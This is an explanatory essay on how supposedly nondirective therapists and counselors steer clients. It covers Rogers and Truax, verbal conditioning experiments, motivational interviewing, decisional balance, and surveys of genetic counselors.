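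Some of the selective responses had little to do with any theory of therapy. Varble's therapists took up about half of their clients' hostile remarks, though individual therapists varied widely. Experienced staff took up hostility less often when the client was angry at them than at someone else, while interns showed no such difference. *Psychotherapists' Conflicts, Defense Preference*, another thesis from the same university, found that therapists with conflicts about hostility were more defensive about it, but found no such pattern for sex or dependency. A therapist could therefore steer clients away from a subject because it made the therapist uncomfortable, without having any view about what the clients should do.

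Kopplin found that clients also influenced therapists. Clients tended to express feelings when therapists asked about them, and therapists tended to ask for more when clients expressed feelings. This makes any result like Murray's hard to interpret, because an increase in some kind of talk might begin with the therapist's interest in it, or the client might begin it for other reasons and the therapist might follow.

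The coding was also rather crude. Kopplin complained that the older system gave the same score to a frightened client who begged for comfort and to one who asked, "may I borrow your matches?" Caracena made finer distinctions, splitting dependency into eight kinds, and two judges scored the same recordings for how often therapists encouraged each kind. The judges agreed adequately on only two kinds, and their scores for some of the others were unrelated.

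The students didn't specifically select therapists who followed Rogers, so their results provide little evidence of how he behaved. Caracena nevertheless cited Murray as evidence that even Rogers was directive, in the sense that mild approval swayed his clients. The theses still make it plausible that such small cues had an effect.

### An invented example with two themes

A therapist could shift a conversation considerably without the client learning anything, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a woman who is unhappy in her marriage talks about either what she wants for herself (theme A) or what she owes her family (theme B). Her therapist reflects every statement accurately but sounds a little warmer about theme A. After a warm reflection of theme A, her next statement stays on that theme with probability 0.8. After a plainer reflection of theme B, she stays on it with probability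 0.6. Otherwise she switches themes.

With a 0.8 chance of continuing each time, she makes five statements in a row about theme A on average before switching. With a 0.6 chance, she makes two and a half about theme B. Of every seven and a half statements, then, five are about what she wants for herself, which is two thirds. If the therapist had reflected both themes equally plainly, so that both probabilities were 0.6, each theme would have filled half the conversation. The general formula for theme A's share, where *a* and *b* are the probabilities of staying on themes A and B, is

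(1 − *b*) / ((1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)),

which gives 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), or two thirds.

Neither the woman nor the therapist would be likely to notice this, because she switches themes freely and often, and the therapist never refuses to discuss her family or offers an opinion. But in an hour with 90 such statements, 60 would be about what she wants, compared with 45 if the therapist had been even-handed.

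In this example, the shift should appear early. Even if the woman begins with theme B, theme A's share comes within one percentage point of its final level after about five statements and stays there. A constant difference in warmth therefore produces a quick shift in the first session and no gradual increase over the following months. A gradual increase requires some other change. The therapist might become warmer still, and if this raised the probability of staying on theme A to 0.9, its share would grow to 80 percent. The woman might also learn to prefer theme A, or find it more pressing for reasons of her own. Murray's observation that approvals became stronger over time is consistent with increasing warmth, though the therapist might also have become more approving because the client was doing better.

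A transcript alone could not establish that the therapist's warmth was responsible. If the woman was more interested in theme A and had a 0.8 chance of staying on it whatever the therapist's tone, it would still take up two thirds of the conversation. One would also need to know how long she stays on theme A when the therapist is less warm about it.

### Truax's analysis

Charles Truax, a psychologist who had worked with Rogers, published a more detailed test in 1966 in the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*. He used recordings of one long, successful therapy conducted by Rogers and randomly sampled short excerpts from them. Each excerpt contained a statement by Rogers, the client's reply and Rogers's next statement. Clinical psychologists rated Rogers's responses for empathy, warmth or acceptance, and directiveness, and rated the client's statements for nine classes of behavior.

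If Rogers's regard was truly unconditional, the ratings of his responses should not have depended on what the client had just said. Truax tested this for each class. He found that Rogers responded differently according to how much the client showed of five of them:

- insight, meaning a new understanding of himself or herself
- learning of discriminations, such as telling apart feelings that he or she had previously lumped together
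- problem orientation, or how far the client focused on his or her problems
- similarity between the client's way of expressing things and the therapist's
- ambiguity, or how vague the client was

Truax found no such dependence for the other four classes, which were anxiety, catharsis (the release of pent-up feeling), blocking (difficulty expressing feelings) and the expression of negative rather than positive feelings.

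During the therapy, four of the five classes of client statement to which Rogers had responded selectively became more frequent. Truax concluded that even Rogers's own therapy involved reinforcement, much as Skinner had claimed in his debate with Rogers. Rogers had said that the therapist's attitudes prompted growth in the client. Truax thought they did so partly because Rogers showed them more after some kinds of statement than after others.

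Chance alone is unlikely to explain the selective responses. Three qualities of response and nine classes of client behavior make 27 possible links, and one or two of these should pass the usual 5 percent test of significance by luck. If one link was enough to show that Rogers responded selectively to a class, about one of the nine classes would qualify by luck, and Truax found five. However, the classes overlap. A client who learns to distinguish guilt from fear has probably also gained an insight and expressed it less vaguely. The five results may reflect only two or three separate tendencies.

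Rater bias is a more serious difficulty. A psychologist who has just read an impressive statement by the client may think better of the whole exchange and rate Rogers's reply as warmer than it was. Researchers can reduce this effect for warmth by having one group rate the client's statements and another rate the therapist's replies, without either group seeing the other half of the conversation. This doesn't work for empathy, because raters need to know what the client said to judge whether a reply shows understanding.

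Even perfectly accurate ratings would not show that Rogers preferred insight, because his empathy could have depended on how clearly the client spoke. A therapist can easily give a precise reflection of "I think I'm angry with her because I'm afraid she's right," but even an excellent therapist may reflect "It's just, I don't know, everything with her" poorly. If clarity explains the difference, Rogers was trying to be neutral but still responded better to some statements than to others.

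### Why insight became more frequent

It is harder to show that Rogers's responses caused the increases. Truax studied only one client, and chose one whose therapy had succeeded. Most therapists would expect a client who is getting better to have more insights, describe feelings more precisely and focus more on his or her problems. These are close to being signs of success, so they would probably increase in a successful case whatever the cause.

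The four classes of behavior to which Rogers responded evenly offer only a limited comparison for judging whether his warmth increased insight. Blocking, one of the four, did not increase, but nobody would expect successful therapy to make a client more blocked. The two groups of behavior would probably have taken different courses even if Rogers had been equally warm about everything.

In a stronger test, a therapist would respond more warmly to insight with some clients and more evenly with others, with clients assigned at random. Laboratory researchers had already shown that an interviewer's "mm-hmm" could increase some kinds of speech, but a study of existing recordings could not vary the therapist's responses. Nobody could know how the client would have talked if Rogers had responded more evenly.

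Truax's study therefore provides fairly good evidence that Rogers responded selectively, at least to ways of talking, but much weaker evidence that his responses changed how the client talked. Behaviorists often overlooked this difference. Bandura (1969), in *Principles of Behavior Modification*, cited Murray and Truax together as showing that Rogers consistently approved some behaviors, which increased, and disapproved others, which declined. This describes Murray's findings fairly but goes beyond Truax's. Truax measured empathy, warmth and directiveness, and showing slightly less empathy is very different from disapproving.

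Bandura also claimed that clients in every school of therapy end up "thoroughly conditioned and converted" to their therapists' beliefs and vocabulary. He thought anyone could see this by comparing transcripts from different schools. Truax's finding that Rogers responded differently to talk that resembled his own makes it plausible that clients pick up a therapist's vocabulary, but it gives less reason to think they adopt the therapist's beliefs. A client may say "I'm experiencing some anger" because the therapist talks that way, without coming any closer to the therapist's views on marriage.

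He also argued that unconditional regard would do no good even if it were possible. He wrote that parents who practiced it would respond affectionately when their children came home with stolen goods. This is a poor objection to Rogers, who allowed limits on behavior. But if a therapist becomes a little warmer after each insight, a client who feels ashamed may well take the warmth as approval, whatever Rogers meant by it.

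### Replies from person-centered therapists

Person-centered therapists can accept that Rogers responded selectively and still deny that he directed his clients. One defense relies on Lietaer's distinction between formal and content reinforcement. Most of Truax's five classes concern form. A client who gains insight can still either leave a marriage or stay in it, and can argue clearly for either. Whether a client expresses negative or positive feelings is closer to content, but Truax found no selective response to that. So Truax's evidence is compatible with Rogers having no influence over what his client decided.

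This defense works less well for Murray's evidence, because sex and dependency are subjects rather than ways of talking. A therapist who discourages dependent statements gives the client less opportunity to conclude that asking for help would be sensible. If both studies are right, Rogers may have favored certain subjects in 1942 and mostly certain ways of talking later, which would fit his own account of how his practice improved. But Murray and Truax used different categories on different clients, so the apparent improvement could come from what each chose to measure.

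Rogers's later writing came closer to openly accepting that therapists respond selectively. In *Empathic*, he drew on Gendlin's idea that people have a continuous flow of experience they can consult to find out what something means to them. He described empathy as pointing to the "felt meaning" of the moment, so that the client can focus on it and take it further. This involves selection, because a therapist who points to one thing leaves out others.

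Rogers gave the example of a man in an encounter group who was saying vaguely negative things about his father. The leader suggested that he might be angry with his father, and the man said he didn't think so. The leader then tried "dissatisfied," which the man accepted with some doubt. Finally the leader suggested "disappointed," and the man agreed at once, saying that his father had never been a strong person. Rogers thought the man was checking each word against something he already felt. His refusal of "angry" supports this, since a man who merely followed the leader would have accepted the first suggestion. Still, the leader supplied all three words, and all were about what was wrong with the father. Nobody suggested "protective" or "sorry for him," so the man had no chance to consider whether those fit better.

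Even a plain reflection involves a choice of this kind. Suppose a client says, "I've been home a week and my mother is already criticizing my haircut." "That's irritating" responds to the feeling, and "She still treats you like a child" responds to what the event means to the client. *Empathy* reports that, by some accounts, 70 percent or more of Rogers's responses were to meaning rather than feeling. This complicates the popular idea that he mainly rewarded people for expressing emotion. But it doesn't make him neutral, because a therapist who responds to meaning still has to choose which meaning to reflect.

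Truax's findings do not refute Grant's principled view either, but only because no recording could count against it. Rogers, however, had hoped to learn from recordings what therapists actually do.

Some of the criticism came from people close to Rogers. *The Psychotherapy of Carl Rogers* (Farber, Brink and Raskin, 1996) collects ten of his cases with commentaries by other therapists. Maria Bowen titled her commentary on his 1983 session with a client called Jill "The Myth of Nondirectiveness." The editors placed it among the "Views from Within," which suggests that by then a therapist could call nondirectiveness a myth and still count as part of Rogers's tradition. The same group includes Natiello's commentary on two of Rogers's 1986 sessions, titled "An Argument for Client Self-Determination."

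Brodley, who defended nondirectiveness more strictly than most, wrote a commentary called "Uncharacteristic Directness" on a 1977 case known as "Anger and Hurt." The word "uncharacteristic" implies that directness was a departure from how Rogers usually worked, whereas "myth" suggests that there was no nondirective practice to depart from. Neither a commentary on one session nor Truax's single case can show how Rogers typically worked. Finding out would require raters to apply the same categories to a random sample of his sessions from each decade, without knowing when each session took place.

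## Experiments that vary how a listener responds

Truax could only study responses that Rogers had already given, whereas an experimenter can decide in advance how the listener will respond. If people offer more opinions whenever the listener agrees with them, and fewer whenever the listener stops, the agreement is probably causing the change. The experimenter can also assign speakers to listeners at random, so that the talkative speakers don't all end up with the warm listener.

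This control makes the experiments less realistic. The early ones mostly used students who had not come for help, and some counted things that no therapist would care about.

### "Mm-hmm" after plural nouns

*The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds* (Greenspoon, 1955) reports the best known of these experiments. *The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning* (Dixon, 1966) describes the procedure. Greenspoon asked people to say words in no particular order. With some of them, he said "mmm-hmm" after every plural noun, and they said more plural nouns than a control group that never heard the sound. Afterward he questioned everyone briefly and excluded those who had noticed the connection from the analysis.

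He also tried "huh-uh," with less consistent results. *A comparison of the reinforcing value of five stimuli conditions* (Kennedy, 1967) reports that "huh-uh" made plural nouns rarer but other words more common, so it did not simply work as a punishment. By the time Kennedy wrote, psychologists had run several hundred experiments of this general type, and most of the published ones had found an effect.

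In this experiment, hearing "mm-hmm" changed which words people said. The experiment measured plural nouns, which aren't what people go to a therapist to talk about, but the result is still relevant to counseling because "mm-hmm" is about the least directive thing a therapist can say.

### Agreeing and paraphrasing in conversation

Verplanck (1955), in *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation*, used a more natural setting, everyday conversation. Seventeen students from his course on the psychology of learning, who had already practiced conditioning on rats, talked with 24 people, mostly friends and roommates, without telling them it was an experiment. The topics included vacations, Marxism, architecture and the pianist Liberace. The students counted every statement the other person made, and separately counted opinions, which had to begin with a phrase such as "I think" or "It seems to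 me." They recorded the counts with marks that looked like doodles.

Each conversation had three ten-minute periods. With 17 of the speakers, the student gave no reaction in the first period, agreed with or paraphrased every opinion in the second, and disagreed with every opinion or fell silent in the third. With the other seven, the student agreed, then fell silent, then agreed again. The percentages below are the median share of statements that were opinions.

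| Speakers | First 10 minutes | Second 10 minutes | Third 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | No reaction: 32% | Agreement or paraphrase: 56% | Disagreement or silence: 33% |
| 7 | Agreement: 57% | Silence: 30% | Agreement: 60% |

All 24 speakers gave a larger share of opinions when the student agreed or paraphrased, and 21 of them gave a smaller share when the student stopped. They didn't talk significantly more overall. A tendency to become more opinionated as a conversation goes on wouldn't explain the results from the group of seven, who became less opinionated in the middle and then recovered.

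Paraphrase matters most for nondirective counseling, because it is very close to Rogers's reflection and does not endorse the opinion. The median share of opinions doubled among the eight speakers whose opinions the student paraphrased and rose by about three quarters among the nine who heard agreement, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The effect of paraphrase also varied much more from speaker to speaker. One speaker's share barely changed, while another's rose to more than eleven times its original level, so that speaker must have offered almost no opinions at first.

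A therapist who reflects only some kinds of statements can therefore expect to hear more of them. But Verplanck's students responded to every opinion, whatever its content, which in Lietaer's terms is formal reinforcement. They changed how often people gave opinions, though the experiment did not test whether they changed which opinions people held. Kennedy describes an experiment by Hildum and Brown that came closer to testing content. People expressed more favorable attitudes toward a philosophy of education when the interviewer said "good," but not when the interviewer said "mm-hmm." This suggests that approval can shift the content of what people say when a bare acknowledgment doesn't, at least on a subject they may not care much about.

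### Who was counting

A serious weakness of Verplanck's experiment is that the students who tried to elicit opinions also counted them. They knew what the experiment should find, and only one used a tape recorder. Verplanck considered whether they had made up their data and rejected the possibility "without hesitation" because of their earlier work and the consistency of the results. He was slightly less sure that they had counted accurately, and he recommended repeating the experiment with recordings.

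Rosenthal (1963), in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, reported that experimenters tend to get the results they expect. In three of his studies, experimenters all read the same instructions to people, who then rated how successful or unsuccessful the faces in photographs looked, on a scale from −10 to +10. Rosenthal told some experimenters to expect an average of about +5 and others to expect about −5. In each study, every experimenter who expected high ratings got a higher average than any who expected low ones. Students who believed that their rats came from a bright strain also got better learning from them than students who believed their rats were dull. Rosenthal did not think cheating explained these findings, since the cheating he knew of had mostly worked against the expected result.

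If Verplanck's students were biased in this way, they may have heard "I think" more often than people said it, in which case the result is an error. Or they may really have drawn out more opinions, but partly by leaning forward or looking interested when one was coming. The listener would then have influenced the speaker, though not only by the means Verplanck was testing. This second possibility is close to what critics suspect therapists of doing.

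The design also lacked a useful comparison, such as students who paraphrased only factual statements or responded at random. After a friend has shown no reaction for ten minutes, a person may be so relieved to get any response that the conversation changes in several ways at once.

### The attempts to repeat it

Azrin, Holz and colleagues (1973), in *The control of the content of conversation through reinforcement*, first published in 1961, tried to repeat Verplanck's experiment and mostly could not complete it. According to Kennedy's summary, only two of 19 student experimenters managed to follow the procedure, and there was evidence that some of the others had partly or completely made up their data. The researchers then tried again with four experienced experimenters, and none of them could finish. When they gave no reaction, all twelve of their conversation partners left the room within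 ten minutes.

This makes Verplanck's data look odd. His students were supposed to begin most of their conversations by giving no reaction for ten minutes, apart from an occasional "What did you say?" Yet the speakers still made a median of about five statements a minute. Seven people left or stopped talking early, all in the last period. Perhaps friends and roommates put up with more than strangers do. The students may also have reacted more than their instructions allowed, or been less honest than Verplanck believed.

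Roger Ulrich, who had worked with Azrin, made a larger attempt with 151 student experimenters. Only about one in five followed the procedure to the end, and their data showed no significant effect when they responded to opinions or when they stopped responding.

If anything, the walkouts show how much people depend on a listener's reactions, since they left when they got none. They don't show that agreement has no influence. Ulrich's result is more direct evidence against Verplanck, though it comes from the 30 or so students who finished, who may have been unusual. It seems safest to give Verplanck's percentages little weight. Casual conversation was a poor setting for the test because a friend who suddenly stops reacting is alarming. An interview is a better setting because people expect the interviewer to say little, and it is much more like therapy.

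### Reflection in interviews

Kennedy ran such a test with 72 women who were training to be teachers. They talked about whatever they liked, and the researchers counted how often they referred to themselves. For the first six minutes, the interviewer gave a fixed response at random moments, about every 25 seconds. The interviewer then tried to give the same response after every self-reference. Each group of twelve heard a different response, and a sixth group served as the control. These were the average changes in the number of self-references:

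| Interviewer's response | Change |
|---|---|
| Short paraphrase | +33% |
| "Mm-hmm" | +26% |
| "Good" | +15% |
| "Mm-hmm" with a nod and smile | −5% |
| "I see" | −8% |
| Control group | −9% |

Only paraphrase and the plain "mm-hmm" differed significantly from the control. This design is better than Verplanck's because the interviewer responded at random in the first period and so was never completely unresponsive. The women usually referred to themselves several times a minute, so the second period contained more responses as well as better-timed ones. But the women who heard "I see" also got more responses and didn't talk about themselves more, so the number of responses is probably not the whole explanation.

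"Mm-hmm" worked but "mm-hmm" with a nod and a smile did not, which is strange because a smile ought to make it more encouraging. The effects also differed among Kennedy's three interviewers, perhaps because the same phrase sounded natural from one and forced from another. Earlier experiments that Kennedy reviewed on reflection, or restating what people said, were also inconsistent. Merbaum found that reflection increased people's emotional statements about themselves, while milder encouragement did not. Powell found that it increased negative statements about the self but not positive ones, and Adams and Frye found that it made people talk about themselves less.

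King (1968), in *Verbal Conditioning and Transfer Effects in an Interview Setting*, tested whether reflection could lead people to describe themselves more favorably or unfavorably, and whether the change would last beyond the interview. King worked at Michigan State University, as Caracena had, and used a similar definition of reflection. Sixty students each had three 20-minute interviews over a few days. The interviewer reflected only favorable statements students made about themselves in one group, only unfavorable ones in a second and both kinds in a third. A fourth group had interviews without this treatment, and another fifteen students had no interviews.

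Reflection increased both favorable and unfavorable statements. This is better evidence about content than Verplanck's, because "I'm a good friend" and "I'm a terrible friend" differ in content, and the interviewer had decided which to reflect. The effect did not carry over to the students' self-ratings on five tests afterward. Scores on the anxiety test did change, but because the students had been interviewed, regardless of which statements the interviewer had reflected.

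King's review of similar experiments mostly supports the same conclusion. In one exception, Ullmann and colleagues had hospital patients tell stories. A nod and "mmm-hmm" after emotional words led to better ratings of the patients' behavior in group therapy, whereas a loud click did not. An effect outside the interview is therefore possible, but researchers had found one much less often than an effect on talk. If a woman spends an hour criticizing herself because her therapist reflects only her self-criticism, King's evidence suggests she may still leave with much the same opinion of herself.

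### Whether speakers noticed

Psychologists argued for years about why these effects occurred. Many behaviorists thought "mm-hmm" automatically strengthened whatever kind of speech it followed, much as food strengthens lever-pressing in a rat. Their opponents thought speakers guessed what the experimenter wanted and went along with it.

The psychologist Donelson Dulany repeated Greenspoon's experiment and questioned the speakers more closely. Dixon reports that none of them could say that the sound followed plural nouns, which fits the automatic view. But 34 of them thought that the experimenter was studying how they associated words, and 11 of these thought that "mm-hmm" came when they stayed in the same category. Those 11 showed the strongest effect, and people with no theory did no better than the control group. The 11 speakers' theory was wrong, but it still led them to say more plural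 nouns. Someone who says "apples," hears "mm-hmm" and decides to stay with fruit will probably go on to "pears" and "plums."

Charles Spielberger and his student Levin found something similar with a sentence-making task. After a short set of questions, some speakers seemed to have learned without noticing anything, but more detailed questions showed that only those who had noticed the pattern had changed. Greenspoon replied that detailed questioning can itself give people the idea. *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* tried to avoid this problem by replacing the interview with a more objective measure, and still found that only aware speakers had changed.

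Dixon and Oakes found evidence that speakers can change without being aware of the listener's influence. They had some speakers name colors between turns to keep them too busy to form theories. These speakers changed as much as the others, but their improvement was no longer significantly related to what they had noticed. However, a speaker might notice something, act on it and forget it by the time of the interview.

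The skeptics became very confident. In 1972 the psychologist William Brewer gave every member of his department at Illinois a manuscript eventually titled "There is no convincing evidence for operant or classical conditioning in adult humans." He later added a note to the accompanying letter, *Dear Colleague (September 29, 1972)* (Brewer, 1972), calling it extraordinarily naive. He was referring to his faith that the best ideas would win, and he did not withdraw his claim about conditioning.

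People who notice a pattern in a listener's responses may go along with it or resist it. In an experiment that Kennedy describes, Ekman, Krasner and Ullmann told some speakers in advance that the experimenter would say "mm-hmm" after a certain kind of word. Those who believed the study measured empathy used more emotional words, while those who believed it measured personal problems used fewer. Presumably people are happy to look empathic but not disturbed. This fits the idea that speakers were complying, since they did so only when it suited them.

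The dispute matters more for how a client could resist steering than for whether the counselor steers. If a woman talks about her fear of miscarriage because she thinks her counselor wants to hear about it, the counselor has influenced the conversation just as much as if she had noticed nothing. But a client who can notice the cue can in principle ignore it, and might do so if the counselor had told her to expect it. She would still need to recognize the cue as a sign of the counselor's preference, and she may not, because "mm-hmm" ordinarily means "go on," and a polite person goes on without asking why the listener said it at that moment.

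Even people who know the procedure well can fail to notice when it is used on them. Verplanck once described his experiment to someone, who then secretly tried it on him in the same conversation. By his own account, he gave more opinions without noticing what the other person was doing.

### Selecting on purpose

Motivational interviewing uses this kind of influence openly. The American psychologist William Miller introduced it in the early 1980s for people with drinking problems, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. The counselor listens with empathy, reflects back what the client says and avoids arguing, much as Rogers would have. But the counselor also has a goal, such as getting the client to drink less, and tries to strengthen the client's own arguments for it. Practitioners call these arguments *change talk* and arguments for carrying on as before *sustain talk*.

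Suppose a man says, "I know I'm drinking too much, but it's the only thing that helps me relax." A counselor could accurately reflect either half. "You can't see another way to unwind" would probably lead him to say more about why he drinks. A counselor using motivational interviewing is more likely to say "It's starting to worry you," and then ask what worries him most. Neither reply contains advice, and he may not realize that the counselor chose between them. Miller and Rollnick teach people to make this choice deliberately, which is similar to what Rogers's critics accused him of doing unintentionally.

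In *Chasing Change Talk* (2010), Lisa Glynn and Theresa Moyers tested whether counselors can evoke more change talk, which is what clients say in favor of changing. Counselors talked with people who had concerns about their drinking, and alternated between two methods within a single session. In some segments they tried to evoke change talk. In the others they used functional analysis, which looks at what leads a person to drink and what happens afterward. Clients produced more change talk in the segments where counselors tried to evoke it.

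Because each client experienced both methods, this difference can't be due to one method having more motivated clients. Switching back and forth also makes it unlikely that clients were just gradually warming up. The result does partly follow from the questions, though, since an honest answer to why someone might want to drink less will be change talk. The experiment shows that counselors can control how much change talk they hear, but it could not show which method led to less drinking later, since the same people had received both.

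The main evidence on later behavior comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (2018), by Molly Magill and her colleagues, found that counselors who used more of the method's techniques heard more change talk from their clients, but also more sustain talk. The balance between the two mattered more than the amount of either. Clients tended to do somewhat better afterward when change talk made up a larger share of what they said about changing, though the relationship was weak. Sustain talk predicted worse results, but more change talk did not reliably predict better ones.

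These are correlations, so they have the same problem as Murray's and Truax's recordings. A man who is already determined to stop drinking will offer many reasons to stop and few to continue, and he'll probably drink less whoever his counselor is. The method depends on the counselor's responses changing what the client says, and on that talk changing what the client does. Experiments support the first step well, but the second is much less certain. King similarly found that reflection changed what students said about themselves but not how they rated themselves afterward, although a client who has come because of a drinking problem has more at stake than a student volunteer.

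### When an even-handed method has a one-sided effect

A counselor who wants to avoid steering a client might explore both sides equally, usually with a *decisional balance*. The client goes through the advantages and disadvantages of changing and of staying the same, and the counselor gives each the same attention. This seems neutral, and counselors once used it widely as part of motivational interviewing.

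Miller and Gary Rose reviewed the evidence on weighing the pros and cons of change in *Motivational Interviewing and Decisional Balance* (2015). They concluded that it tends to weaken commitment to change in people who are still undecided, but may strengthen it in people who have already decided to change. If this is right, a counselor who treats the pros and cons identically can still move undecided clients away from change.

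One way this could happen is that the client didn't arrive with an even split. Suppose a heavy drinker, talking to someone who just let him talk, would mention six reasons to cut down and two reasons to carry on. A counselor working through a decisional balance asks him for four of each. If people are influenced by the arguments they hear themselves make, he has now spent half the conversation persuading himself to keep drinking, when he would otherwise have spent a quarter of it that way. In general, if a client's own share of arguments for change is *p*, an exercise that holds it to one half shifts it by

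0.5 − *p*,

which is a shift of −0.25 for this man. A client who arrived with two reasons to cut down and six to carry on would move just as far in the other direction. So the exercise would have no overall effect on a group whose starting points were spread evenly around one half. But people who seek help with their drinking have usually started to think that they should drink less, and an even split will tend to push such a group back toward drinking.

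Indecision can also favor one side. A man who can't decide whether to stop drinking goes on drinking. If a careful review of both sides leaves him feeling that they are equally strong, it has favored the default, which is to keep drinking. The same could apply to the woman deciding about amniocentesis. If she is still weighing the arguments when the time for the test passes, she goes without it, even if her counselor gave each choice equal time.

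The exercise seems to strengthen the commitment of people who have already decided, perhaps because they can find an answer to each reason for drinking. This explanation is speculative, and so is applying the evidence to pregnancy, because it comes mostly from habits such as drinking and smoking, where nearly everyone agrees on which choice is healthier.

Miller and Rose think a decisional balance is the right procedure when the counselor wants to remain neutral, but the wrong one when the aim is to help someone change. Miller and Rollnick give similar advice for choices in which the counselor has no good reason to prefer an outcome, such as whether to donate a kidney to a relative. The counselor should consciously decide not to influence the choice, then give both options equal attention and avoid accidentally drawing out one side's arguments. They call this stance *equipoise*. Their method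 needs such a rule more than Rogers's did, because they have trained counselors to draw out the arguments for change.

This advice keeps a counselor neutral in aim and conduct but not in effect, since by Miller and Rose's own account the balanced procedure can shift people who haven't made up their minds. A counselor who didn't want to influence a possible kidney donor's choice might do better to reflect her reasons in the proportion she gave them. If she gave six reasons to donate and two reasons not to, the counselor would reflect six and two. An observer would see this as pressure to donate and would think a session with four of each was fair, even though the balanced session might be the one that changed her mind.

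## What genetic counselors say they do and what recordings of sessions show

Nearly all genetic counselors say they believe in nondirectiveness, yet many say they would push certain clients toward a decision. Researchers have surveyed counselors about this since the 1980s, and a few have recorded sessions. The clients in these recordings sought counseling about their own families, unlike most of the students who talked to interviewers in the laboratory. Like the recordings of psychotherapy, these are better evidence of what counselors said than of how it affected clients.

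### Support in general, advice in particular cases

For *Attitudes of genetic counselors*, Wertz and Fletcher (1988) surveyed 1,053 medical geneticists in 18 countries, and 677 replied. Between 92 and 94 percent considered nondirective approaches appropriate. American counselors had given similar answers in an earlier survey. But a geneticist could consider these approaches appropriate and still think some clients need advice.

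Wertz later asked about particular diagnoses. In a survey that covered 36 countries, 2,906 geneticists said how they would counsel parents after a prenatal test had found each of 21 conditions. These are the percentages who would counsel in favor of abortion:

| Condition | UK | Northern Europe | Southern Europe | Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down syndrome | 10% | 34% | 47% | 63% |
| Cystic fibrosis | 10% | 33% | 43% | 63% |
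| Huntington disease | 10% | 21% | 34% | 48% |

Outside North America, the UK and Australia, many geneticists said they would give directive, pessimistic counseling for many of the conditions. A geneticist who describes only the worst cases of Down syndrome, for example, can steer clients toward abortion without recommending it.

Countries may differ less in practice than these figures suggest. Geneticists have little reason to hide that they direct patients in countries where doctors usually do so. A British geneticist knows that the profession disapproves of directing patients, and may leave it out of a questionnaire or not notice doing it.

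Directive geneticists don't all push the same way. *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name* (Chańska and Grunt-Mejer, 2022) cites the psychologist Theresa Marteau and her colleagues, who compared geneticists in Britain, Germany and Portugal. The Germans leaned toward advising against abortion and the Portuguese toward proposing it. Averaging the two groups might have shown almost no lean, although many women would have met a doctor with a clear preference.

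Counseling also varies with the condition and the counselor's profession. Marteau, Drake and Bobrow (1994), in *Counselling following diagnosis of a fetal abnormality*, asked obstetricians, clinical geneticists and genetic nurses how they counseled parents after a diagnosis. The three groups agreed about only two conditions, cleft lip and anencephaly. Most respondents said they counseled parents toward ending the pregnancy for anencephaly, in which most of the brain fails to develop and the baby dies before or soon after birth. All three groups were more likely to be nondirective about sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that can be mild or very severe.

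This pattern suggests that professionals leave the decision to parents mainly when they find it difficult themselves. Surgeons can repair a cleft lip, and nobody can treat anencephaly, so professionals may have felt that the right choice was obvious in both cases. But if counselors are nondirective only when they have no firm opinion, clients get little protection from their counselors' opinions. Parents who want to continue a pregnancy with anencephaly, perhaps to hold the baby briefly, need that protection more than parents who agree with their doctor.

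In a 1997 American survey by Dianne Bartels and her colleagues, nearly all the genetic counselors endorsed nondirectiveness, and most also said they were sometimes directive. Chańska and Grunt-Mejer suggest that counselors treat nondirectiveness as their main aim but let other values override it in some cases. On this reading, the counselors weren't being hypocritical, but their support for nondirectiveness is weak evidence of what they will do in a given session.

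### Exceptions in more recent practice

Chańska and Grunt-Mejer surveyed 35 clinical geneticists in Poland in 2016, nearly a third of the country's total. Of these, 25 called nondirectiveness very important and nine called it important. But 22 of the 35 also said that a geneticist should sometimes be directive. The most common reason was that the patient's decision might turn out badly, for example by endangering her health. Eight mentioned irresponsible decisions about having children. One would intervene if a woman wanted to end a pregnancy because of a mild defect.

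The researchers then listed six things a geneticist might do and asked which were directive:

| Geneticist's behavior | Called it directive |
|---|---|
| Telling a patient not to end the pregnancy | 86% |
| Answering "What would you do if you were in my position, doctor?" | 77% |
| Telling her to take a genetic test | 74% |
| Withholding some information | 71% |
| Giving overly optimistic information | 66% |
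| Giving overly pessimistic information | 66% |

More of these geneticists objected to answering a direct question than to distorting the facts. This seems the wrong way around. A woman who hears "I would probably end it" knows it is an opinion and can disagree with it. But if her doctor exaggerates how ill the child will be, she may base what feels like an independent decision on something false. Some of the geneticists may have thought that slanting the facts was wrong but that "directive" was the wrong word for it. Even so, a geneticist who understood the rule this way could break it without realizing.

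The geneticists' general views didn't predict very well what they would do in a particular case. Nine thought that women who rule out abortion should not have invasive tests, such as amniocentesis. Later in the same questionnaire, they were asked about a 42-year-old woman who had a child with Down syndrome, wanted to know whether her next child would have it too, and said she would continue the pregnancy either way. Seven of the eight objectors who answered said they would refer her for the test.

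Polish geneticists also controlled access to the tests. Only eight of the 35 considered a woman's own request enough reason for an invasive test, while 17 would accept extreme anxiety. At the time, a woman could legally end a pregnancy because of a severe fetal malformation only if a geneticist or an obstetrician certified it. A geneticist who refuses a referral or a certificate has made the decision for the woman without giving any advice. Researchers who look for advice in surveys and recordings would miss this almost completely.

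Eichinger and colleagues interviewed German and Swiss geneticists and found that those who used the word "non-directive" meant very different things by it. Some gave information in the most neutral words they could find and left the rest to the family. Others aimed to reach a joint decision. A few thought it acceptable to steer parents toward the "right" choice, as long as they recommended it and didn't order it.

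One Swiss geneticist claimed to push parents only when they had a small child with a genetic condition, might have another affected child, and didn't seem to realize how much harder life would become as the first one grew. But the geneticist also said, "when the people, they say no, I challenge them." The purpose was to make sure that parents had thought their decision through. If a counselor challenges only refusals, though, she can increase the number of couples who accept a test and still honestly say that she only asked people to think again. Suppose 60 of 100 couples accept a test at first and 40 decline, and a challenge changes the minds of a quarter of those who hear it. Ten of the 40 will switch, and 70 couples will have the test.

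Others made exceptions for urgent cases. Several would tell the parents of a critically ill newborn that genetic testing was necessary because it might reveal a treatment, which is ordinary medical advice. One geneticist gave a clear opinion when he or she found an abortion ethically unjustified. That exception is harder to defend, since most of the interviewees who discussed abortion thought nondirectiveness mattered most there.

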